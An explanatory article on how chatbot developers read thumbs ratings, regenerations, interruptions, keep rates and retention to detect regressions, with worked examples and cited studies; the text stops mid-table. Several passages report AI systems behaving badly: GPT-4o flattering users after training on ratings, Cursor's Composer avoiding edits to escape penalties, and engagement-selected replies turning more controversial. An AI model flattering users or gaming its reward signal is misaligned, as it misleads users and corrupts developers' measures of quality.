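# User Feedback as a Signal of Chatbot Regressions: Ratings, Regenerations and Usage Data

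## What chatbot companies log and what a regression is

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation, using a language model (a neural network that produces text) to write its replies. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), keep changing them. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, or change how long it spends on an answer. Most changes are meant to improve the product, but some make it worse. The company may learn this from its own tests or from users, who click a thumbs-down button, ask the chatbot to answer again, complain, or leave.

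A regression is a change by the developer that makes the product worse in some respect. The term comes from software engineering, where it usually means that something that used to work has stopped working. Regressions are harder to define for a chatbot, because "working" includes tone and judgement, on which users disagree. Companies are therefore interested in records of how people use the chatbot, and the central question is what a developer can conclude about quality when one of these measures changes or stays flat. Thumbs-up ratings can fall because the model got worse, but also because the server is slow or a school holiday has changed who is using the service. A flat measure may mean that nothing broke or that users did not notice what broke.

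### How an update reaches users

OpenAI described its release process in unusual detail in May 2025, just after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year.

Each update begins with a base model that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts and the training system scores the answers, adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

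A reward signal is a score that a model is trained to increase. OpenAI combines several, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict people's judgements, and its predictions serve as a reward signal. Developers use reward models because training generates far more answers than people could read and rate.

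An update usually bundles many small adjustments, which OpenAI tests separately and then merges into one candidate. This makes faults harder to trace, because changes that look harmless on their own can cause problems when combined.

OpenAI then reviews the candidate model. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and they don't need live users. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss. Some safety evaluations could block a launch, but in early 2025 these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

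The next step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. OpenAI ran its test on a small number of people and looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. This was the first evidence from people who did not work for the company and used the model for their own problems.

If the results satisfy the company, it releases the update more widely, often in stages. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, paying customers got it first, and the free and low-cost plans followed from the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A staged release like this limits the damage from a bad version, but a gap between subscribers' and free users' ratings is weak evidence about the model, because the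 two groups differ in many other ways.

After releasing its April update, OpenAI spent two days reviewing early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Because a prompt is only text, OpenAI could quickly change it to lessen the problem. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

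Automated monitoring can prompt a rollback, as user complaints can, and the problem it detects may be outside what the update was meant to improve. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

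### Three kinds of regression

The most familiar kind of regression is a loss of task ability, where the chatbot writes worse code or gets more sums wrong. A good alternative to user feedback here is to give the old and new versions the same problems and count the correct answers. This only catches regressions on tasks that somebody thought to include.

A change in behaviour is harder to count. The model may solve the same problems as before but lecture, refuse or flatter more. Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a sycophantic model goes along with the user's view even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so by the company's own standard more flattery is a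 regression even if users enjoy it.

Developers rely on users most when judging a chatbot's behaviour, because their own tests measure it poorly. When OpenAI reduced needless caveats and dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wrote that problems of tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". In August 2024, the company released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, judging by experiments and comments, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed.

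The remaining kind is a fault in the surrounding product: the prompt, the settings, the memory of the conversation, or the machines that run the model. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three separate changes that hurt Claude Code, its programming assistant, in about six weeks.

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Others then found the assistant less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
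- On 26 March it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it had done, and users met a forgetful, repetitive program. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a prompt line limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%, and the line came out on 20 April.

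Product faults can look like other kinds of regression to users, since a bad line in a prompt can reduce coding ability just as bad training can. But developers have to look for them outside the model, where tests of the model alone will miss them. People who used Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected throughout. The three changes also affected different groups of users on different dates, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

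In an earlier episode, Claude users reported degraded answers in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the degraded answers to three bugs in the systems that serve the model, which run on three hardware platforms. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the resolution to 17 September. In both years, the early complaints looked much like those any large service receives in a normal week.

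### Worse for whom?

The definition of a regression includes the words "in some respect", so a change can be a regression even if it improves the chatbot in other respects. Longer thinking, for example, generally gives better answers but always takes more time. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Three months later Anthropic restored the longer setting after Claude Code users said they would rather have the intelligence by default and choose speed for simple jobs. A programmer who leaves an assistant working on a large task probably has more patience than somebody asking for a recipe, so the same setting can be an improvement for one and a regression for the other.

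OpenAI's January change also mistakenly lowered the "extended" setting, which was for people who wanted the model to think longer. The company did not restore it until 4 February.

Such conflicts are unavoidable in a mass product. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an upgrade when it launched in August 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that users were mourning older models that had served them as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that developers were complaining of worse performance. When OpenAI replaced the default model again in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

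An average over all users can therefore rise while a sizeable group is worse off. Whether the developer notices depends on what data it has recorded and whether it can break that data down by type of user and task.

### What the companies record

Explicit ratings are judgements that users give on purpose, usually a thumbs up or thumbs down beneath an answer. Companies often store more than the rating itself. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that, for its business products, the company keeps the whole related conversation and its settings for up to five years. It removes the user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. This protects the user, but it means that an analyst can read what went wrong in the conversation without being able to check whether the same person gives every answer a thumbs down.

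Other ratings are stored with almost no context. Claude Code sometimes asks users how the session is going and records only their rating, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A second, optional question asks for permission to see the transcript. If ratings fall and few users give permission, the company has little information to explain the drop.

In side-by-side choices, users compare answers instead of rating a single one. In AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, users occasionally see two answers to their prompt and pick one. According to Google's *Feedback*, the company saves the prompt, the answers on offer, the choice, any comments, and technical details including which model wrote the response. Recording the model is essential because without a version label on each rating, nobody can connect a change in the ratings to a particular update.

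Implicit signals are user actions from which the company infers satisfaction, such as regenerating an answer, switching to another model or abandoning the conversation. Users may not intend them as feedback. Much of this data arrives as telemetry, which is usage data that a product automatically sends to its maker. Claude Code's telemetry covers speed, reliability and usage patterns but excludes code and file names. It is normally off for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services, so Anthropic has much more data on some groups of users than on others, regardless of who chooses to give feedback.

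Written reports take users the most effort and carry the most detail. The feedback command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Anthropic said that people who used the command, and others who posted specific, reproducible examples online, made it possible to find and fix the faults of spring 2026.

### One signal, three uses

A company can use the same thumbs-down to detect a fault, decide whether to launch an update, or train the next model, and each use has different requirements.

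A signal can reveal a regression without measuring quality fairly, as long as it changes soon enough after something breaks to be useful. Content flags revealed the faulty o4-mini version, though they do not measure user satisfaction. The usual problem is noise. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

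A launch decision requires more than an alarm does, because the company has to judge whether the new version is better overall. A comparison based on user feedback leaves out anything important that users don't notice or don't mind. An alarm that misses such problems can still be useful, but a launch test that misses them may approve a version that has them.

Training is the most demanding use of feedback, because it will reinforce whatever raises the signal, including things that have little to do with good answers. Feedback other than thumbs ratings can also be used for training. GPT-5 launched with a router that sends each question to a faster or a more thorough model. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's technical documentation that it continuously trains the router on users' switches between models, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness. A user who switches models out of impatience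 therefore also has a small effect on the router's training.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in all these roles for its April 2025 GPT-4o update. It added a reward signal based on the ratings, consulted them in the A/B test that helped persuade it to launch, and reviewed user feedback afterward to see how the launch had gone.

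## What thumbs ratings measure and who gives them

A company can summarise its thumbs ratings with two figures. The rating rate is the share of answers that users rate, and the positivity rate is the share of those ratings that are thumbs up. If users rate 1,600 out of 100,000 answers and 850 of those ratings are thumbs up, the rating rate is 1.6% and the positivity rate is 53%. The positivity rate excludes the 98,400 unrated answers, so it reflects overall quality only if users are as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one.

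In a hypothetical example, 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad. Users give a thumbs up to 1% of good answers and a thumbs down to 5% of bad ones, and they never rate a good answer down or a bad answer up. An update then raises the share of bad answers to 15%. The table shows the ratings to expect from 100,000 answers if users keep rating at the same rates, and if instead some disappointed users stop rating, so that only 2.5% of bad answers get a thumbs down.

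| | Bad answers | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Rating rate | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 900 | 500 | 1.4% | 64% |
| After it, same habits | 15,000 | 850 | 750 | 1.6% | 53% |
| After it, disappointed users rate half as often | 15,000 | 850 | 375 | 1.2% | 69% |

If users' rating habits stay the same, positivity falls from 64% to 53%, correctly indicating a regression. If disappointed users stop rating, positivity rises to 69%, even though the answers got worse by the same amount. In both cases the rating rate moves in the opposite direction from positivity, because extra thumbs down raise the rating rate and lower positivity. A company watching only the rating rate might mistake the rise to 1.6% in the first case for growing enthusiasm.

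The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down equals the ratio of good answers to bad ones, multiplied by the chance that a user rates a good answer and divided by the chance that a user rates a bad one. Before the update, that is 9 × 1% ÷ 5%, or 1.8. The company can observe this ratio but not the numbers that produce it. If users rated about 3.1% of bad answers after the update instead of 5%, positivity would stay at 64% and wouldn't reflect the regression at all. Counting thumbs down per answer is no more reliable, since they fall by a quarter in the last row.

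### How often users rate answers

The low rating rates in the example are realistic. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant for Google's own programmers. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 regular users took about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) covers Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds and summarises scientific papers. Users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of its reports in 2025. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) found higher rates for a chatbot at Amazon, with 58 ratings on 1,413 questions in February 2025 (4.1%) and 212 on 6,616 in March (3.2%). These are specialised tools, and the rates for ChatGPT or Claude could well be different.

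Such figures are easy to misread because the share of users who rate anything is much higher than the share of messages that get rated. The best public example is BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 of its conversations. Of its users, 31% gave at least one rating, and 19% of the conversations contained one, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier paper's figure that only 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback. That is far below BlenderBot 3's 31% if it really refers to users, but it would be ordinary as the share of answers rated.

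Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity to programmers not wanting to interrupt their work to rate a tool. The design of the buttons also affects how often users give ratings. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. In others, users had to hover over an answer, hold a finger on it or open a menu before the buttons appeared. Nearly all the products with feedback tools asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback, or asked for it in as much detail. Some asked only for negative feedback on mobile but for both kinds on the web. A redesign, or a shift of users from computers to phones, can therefore change the rates of both positive and negative ratings without any change to the model.

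*Feedback by Design* (2026) compared ChatGPT with an interface built to help users formulate feedback. Participants gave significantly more feedback with the new interface, and more precise feedback, but it took more effort and some comments were still vague.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is error that arises when the people who respond differ from those who do not. The best-studied parallel to thumbs ratings is the online product review. Star ratings on shopping sites typically form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and very few in between. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* describes research on hundreds of millions of reviews, many of them extreme and most favourable.

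The J shape has two causes. People mostly buy products they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely review it. Delighted or angry buyers are also more likely to write reviews than buyers who thought the product was all right. When researchers had everyone in an experiment review the same music CD, the ratings had a single peak in the middle of the scale, and their average was lower than that of the CD's J-shaped ratings on Amazon.

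Chatbot ratings are open to both problems. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it and rating it, and lukewarm users have little reason to click anything. The second problem is harder to spot with thumbs than with stars. When lukewarm buyers don't rate a product, the gap can be seen in the small number of three-star reviews, but thumbs have no middle option where such a gap could appear.

This makes the share of positive ratings nearly useless for comparing products. It was about 15% for Amazon's chatbot in March 2025, about half for BlenderBot 3, and 79.8% in a sample of 563,612 ratings of Claude analysed in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). These products had different users and tasks, and their users may have had different thresholds for complaint.

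Comparing ratings over time within one product holds some of these differences constant, but it can still give contradictory results. In the Amazon figures, thumbs down fell from 3.4% to 2.7% of questions from February to March, which suggests an improvement, while positivity fell from 17% to 15%, which suggests a decline. With so few ratings, both changes could be chance.

Amazon had updated the chatbot between the two periods, and Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate the effect. In a sample covering all kinds of question, the 134 direct ratings indicated a clear rise in satisfaction. They also built a statistical model to predict ratings from automated quality scores, which exist for every answer, rated or not. Applied to 3,302 questions, the model indicated a small decline in satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection, and they may be right, since the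 automated scores for relevance, completeness and faithfulness to sources had dropped. However, the model isn't an independent check, because it was trained on the same voluntary ratings. The study also compared one month with the next, without random assignment.

The Claude ratings raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Better models could explain the rise, but the mix of rated conversations also changed, with software development making up a shrinking share. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that raters are a self-selected group who may favour very good and very bad interactions. The sample also contains almost the same number of ratings for each full month, so it cannot show whether users were rating more or fewer answers, the check suggested in the worked example.

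Positivity can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the answers to each kind of request stay as good as before. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study quoted in National Review, found that users rated ChatGPT more highly when they asked for information or advice than when they asked it to carry out a task, and that requests for information or advice were growing faster. Suppose positivity is 85% for questions and 75% for tasks. If questions grow from 50% to 70% of all ratings, overall positivity rises from 80% to 82%, which could hide a small regression.

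Less is known about who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about how and why they gave feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited them through online forums, social media and a site that pays people to take surveys, so the figures may reflect who uses those sites as much as who gives thumbs ratings.

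Statisticians can try to correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of answer that users seldom rate. This requires some idea of how likely users are to rate good and bad answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from assumed values for these likelihoods. It treats them as properties of the feedback buttons and assumes they carry over from one model to the next as long as the buttons stay the same. That assumption fails in the last row of the worked example.

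### Careless and hostile raters

Some ratings are not sincere judgements. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) distinguished "helpers", who engage with the bot in good faith, from "trolls", who do not, and expected both among its public users. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations with the bot as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

It is hard to tell from one odd rating whether a user is a troll, but the user's full set of ratings can show it. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the ratings and used it to predict the others. They discarded all of a user's ratings if too many disagreed with the predictions. Training on the remaining ratings raised a classifier's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

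A classifier trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, although users had given roughly four times as many ratings. Some of its advantage comes from the test, which used crowdworkers' judgements as the correct answers. Still, the result suggests that hostile users were not the main source of noise, or that the filter missed most of them.

Filtering by user can remove sincere people whose unusual tastes make them look like trolls, which leaves ratings that are less varied than users' opinions. It also requires the company to link each person's ratings, which would be difficult with feedback from Anthropic's business customers because Anthropic removes identities from it.

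Users' ratings were still somewhat informative in hostile conversations. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked in those conversations and 77% of the messages that users had left unrated, a small difference in the expected direction.

### What a thumb is about

A sincere rating can still be ambiguous. A user may be reacting to the answer's correctness, tone, length or speed. A thumbs-down on a refusal may mean that the model was too cautious, or that it was right to decline and the user was annoyed. After twenty minutes without progress, a user may give the latest message a thumbs-down to complain about the whole conversation, even though that message is fine.

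Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback tool and found that they disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought the thumbs applied to the text just generated, and others thought they applied to the whole feature. When an answer combined text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs applied only to the listings. Participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But some of those asked to imagine a harmful answer or a technical fault looked for a way to report it instead, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs could therefore miss some of the most serious problems.

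A follow-up question can help identify the reason for a rating, but only as far as the answer options allow. After a thumbs-down, BlenderBot 3 let users choose between off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and "other". False statements were therefore grouped with gibberish, and users could complain about speed only under "other". Frik and colleagues found that such menus always covered output quality but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content.

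Typed comments are clearer than binary ratings, which lose most of the detail in a mixed verdict. One Asta user wrote that a report was "very good" but needed a historical component, and another called the tool amazing and asked for a PDF. Haddad and colleagues suspect that some people typed in the feedback box thinking they were continuing a conversation with the assistant.

Thumbs up are also hard to interpret, because users may be rewarding flattery. The "Love Reactions" that Meta used in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mainly captured positive tone.

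### Does a thumbs-down mean that something went wrong?

Users who press thumbs-down presumably have a reason, since doing so takes effort and brings no immediate reward. BlenderBot 3 allows a direct test of whether their ratings indicate faults, because Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of several thousand messages as good or bad and took the majority view.

The crowdworkers called 17.5% of the unrated messages bad, and 10.3% of those that users had liked. For messages with a thumbs-down, the figure was about 51%, after weighting the four recorded reasons by how often users gave them. Crowdworkers were thus about three times as likely to call a message bad if it had a thumbs-down than if it was unrated. This makes a thumbs-down quite informative, but the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users had disliked.

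Based on these figures, users gave a thumbs-down to about 6% of the bad messages and about 1% of the good ones. Good messages were so much more common that they received nearly as many thumbs-downs as the bad ones. A thumbs-down becomes a less reliable sign of a bad message as chatbots improve. If only 5% of messages were bad and users gave thumbs-downs at the same rates, about one thumbs-down in five would mark a bad message.

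The crowdworkers could make mistakes, so the users were probably right more than half the time. An outsider can tell that a reply is fluent and on topic but may not know what the user was trying to find out. Crowdworkers approved of 38% of the messages that users had marked as off topic, but 70% of those marked "other", where users may have objected to something that the text alone doesn't show. But users make mistakes too. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct answer that they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

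Individual thumbs ratings don't have to be right to help detect regressions. If users wrongly object to 1% of good answers every week, a jump in thumbs down still means that something has changed. But a new button, a different mix of tasks or an influx of new users can also change the rate of wrong objections, so a company has to rule these out before blaming the model.

The absence of thumbs down is much weaker evidence. Users left about 93% of BlenderBot 3's bad messages unrated.

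## What regeneration, abandonment and conversation length can mean

Users who don't rate responses still leave implicit signals, which cover far more of a chatbot's use than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. But people often do the same thing for opposite reasons. For each of seven common signals, the table gives an explanation that indicates a fault, one that doesn't, and data that would help to tell them apart.

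| What the user does | Possible fault | Innocent reading | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerates the answer | The answer was wrong or useless | The user wants a second poem or more names | Which version the user keeps |
| Stops the answer midway | It was off track or too slow | The user has read enough | What the user writes next |
| Edits the prompt | The chatbot misunderstood it | The user forgot a detail or had a new idea | What the user changed |
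| Copies the answer | The user is taking it to another chatbot for correction | The user is putting it to use | Whether the text survives in the user's work |
| Leaves | The user gave up | The problem is solved | Whether the same question comes up again later |
| Does not return the next day | The user has lost trust | The user has nothing to ask | How often that user normally visits |
| Takes many turns | The user is repairing repeated errors | The task is large or the conversation absorbing | Whether the requests repeat |

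### Asking for another answer

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues define the retry rate as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once. In one of their training schemes, they labelled every regenerated response unsatisfactory and every other response acceptable, though either label can be wrong.

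Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and users regenerate 20% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 answers at these rates and after two different changes.

| | Bad answers regenerated | Good answers regenerated | Regeneration rate | Share of regenerated answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3.80% | 53% |
| Bad answers rise to 12% | 2,400 | 1,760 | 4.16% | 58% |
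| Users regenerate 2.4% of good answers | 2,000 | 2,160 | 4.16% | 48% |

At the starting point, only about half of the regenerated answers are bad, and users don't retry another 8,000 bad answers. The regeneration rate then rises to 4.16% whether the model gets worse or users become slightly more inclined to ask for second versions, perhaps because a redesign made the button bigger. The company can't tell which happened from the rate alone, but it could find out by having people judge a sample of the regenerated answers. If the model got worse, 58% would be bad, compared with 48% if users became more inclined to regenerate. About 400 judgements would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, provided the judges can recognise a bad answer.

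Requests for more variety are the hardest to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts users' follow-up messages so that developers can train on them. One user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for another 20. The paper classes the last request as a "re-attempt without feedback". It gives the same label to a message from a user who repeated a request for wallpaper prompts and added only the word "Best". The user who wanted wallpaper prompts was probably disappointed, but the one who wanted camp themes may have liked the first 40 enough to want more.

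### Rewording and interrupting

When a user edits a prompt or sends a reworded one, the company learns a little more than it does from a button press, because it can compare the two wordings. Without that comparison, a count of reworded prompts is easy to misread. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) examined Adobe Express, a design program in which users can either search a template gallery or ask an AI assistant. In August 2026, the reformulation rate was 33.1% in the gallery and 44.4% in the assistant's chat.

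A second gallery search usually means that the first results were no good. Liang and colleagues infer that people in the chat mostly wanted to change a design already in front of them, with requests such as "make it bluer", because chat prompts rarely led to a template search. They did not sort the messages by purpose. When people used the assistant in the editor, the rate was only 30.6%, so a shift of users from the editor to the chat would raise the overall rate even if the assistant stayed the same.

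A low retry rate can also hide a failure. If the template search fails and the model answers from its own knowledge instead, the user may see no reason to retry.

Interruptions matter most with coding agents, which carry out a programming task in many steps and may work for minutes at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of why people stop Claude Code midway. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. But in 7% they had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% their requirements had changed. The 32% may also include cases where the user had left out context the agent needed.

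Experienced users interrupted about 9% of work steps and new users about 5%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate can therefore rise as users gain experience. A fair comparison of two versions of the agent needs users with similar experience and the same approval settings.

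Interruptions also show only a small part of users' dissatisfaction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected in writing after about 46%. The user's next message often explains an interruption. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, uses a language model to judge from that message whether the person corrected the agent, rejected its work, merely stopped it, or redirected it to a different approach.

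Sometimes the software produces a signal the user didn't intend. A user of the code editor Cursor complained in a forum post, *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, that pausing the agent undid its edits. If Cursor counted undone edits as rejections, it would have recorded a rejection each time this happened, even when the user had only paused to check something.

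### Keeping the work

Copying an answer suggests that it was useful, but the chatbot company rarely sees what happens after the user pastes it. Makers of coding agents can see more because the code stays in files that their tools can read again. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes.

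These measures can support each other because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that when Cursor tested an improved version of its Composer model, edit persistence rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. However, Cursor had trained the model on such signals, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

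A keep rate also leaves out the edits that an agent never makes. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they were also tracking how often it made edits.

Users sometimes keep code that isn't good. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, the versions that developers save to a project's history. The share was 55.9% when people and agents wrote the committed code together, and 65.0% when the agent wrote practically all of it. The higher figure could mean that the agent's output was better, or that users checked it less closely. An automated security scan gives some reason to suspect the latter. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the commits written almost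 wholly by agents, compared with 0.15 in the joint ones. The scan isn't conclusive, because the projects and tasks also differed, but keep rates need this kind of check.

In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. A keep rate doesn't measure how good that help was.

Usage figures also depend heavily on what the company counts as use. At Adobe, the share of chat activity with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5% depending on which actions qualified. If the definition changes between two releases, the resulting shift could easily be larger than any effect of the model.

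### Leaving and coming back

A conversation that ends after one answer may have succeeded or failed. One person asks how many cups 200 grams of flour makes, reads the answer and closes the window. Another asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, gets a wrong explanation, closes the window and asks a colleague. In the logs, both conversations consist of one question, one answer and no rating. A company will misjudge the first if it treats leaving as failure, or the second if it treats brevity as efficiency. Search engines have long had the same difficulty with searches that end without a click.

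If the spreadsheet user comes back an hour later with the same formula, the company can correct its first impression, but only if it links the two sessions. Reading behaviour could also help. Chang and colleagues used mouse movements and eye tracking to predict which of two answers a person preferred, and found these features more informative than the length of the answers or which model had written them. But few users would let a chatbot company track their eye movements, and a user may carefully read an answer that turns out to be wrong.

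Poor record-keeping can make satisfied users look as if they gave up. In Adobe's chat, the recorded abandonment rate was 59.5%, but this included people who left the chat and exported their design, because the system logged the export under a new session. Liang and colleagues propose reporting cases with no sign of either use or failure as a separate category, "unobserved", instead of guessing. This makes the data look less complete, but it shows a company how many of its supposed abandonments are cases where it doesn't know what happened.

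The opposite problem arises when failed sessions never enter the data. An automated judge gave the recorded SWE-chat sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 65.9 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero.

A user returning is usually stronger evidence that a chatbot is good than a user leaving is that it is bad, but returns take longer to measure. Irvine and colleagues define retention on a given day as the fraction of users who use the chatbot that many days after their first conversation. Chai normally targeted day-30 retention, so each group of users had to stay with the same version for a month, by which time a bad release would have done most of its damage.

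People also stay or leave for reasons unrelated to quality. A student may stop using a chatbot in July because classes are over, and an employee may keep using a poor one because the firm allows no other. When Nam and colleagues followed programmers at Google over two successive four-week periods, the tone of a person's messages in the first period correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant at all in the second. Unhappier users were less likely to return, as expected, but tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

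A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention may not match what the company cares about. It also measures the average time spent per visiting user, which has the same problem, since a user may spend that time enjoying the conversation or trying to get a usable reply.

### How long a conversation lasts

Chai treats long conversations as good ones, which is at least plausible for an entertainment app. Irvine and colleagues measured the average number of messages a user sends per session. They then used a reward model to choose among several candidate replies, based on signs of engagement in earlier conversations. That average rose by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%.

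By contrast, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with Google's coding assistant lasted about ten turns when programmers sounded negative, six when they sounded positive and four when they sounded neutral. Part of the difference may arise because longer conversations offer more opportunities to express any feeling. But the pattern also fits programmers repeatedly telling the assistant that the code still doesn't run. Zed, which makes a code editor, warns readers of its published usage figures that a shorter session might produce better code.

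So a company needs to know what the extra turns contain. Repeated requests and pasted error messages suggest repair work. New questions that build on earlier answers suggest interest, or a bigger job. Dependence is harder to recognise because each conversation may look pleasant on its own. Signs such as lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down would appear in the person's life over longer periods, and chat logs contain little of that unless the user mentions it.

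Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot's replies are selected to produce such signals. Using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot 3 and users' responses to them, they trained a classifier for each signal to predict whether a message would produce it. A BlenderBot model, which they did not retrain, then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the classifier picked the one it rated most likely to produce the signal.

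Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the chatbot's ordinary ones, and a language model labelled the controversial or unfriendly ones. Each preference figure below is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal used to choose replies | Preference over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
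| The user replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
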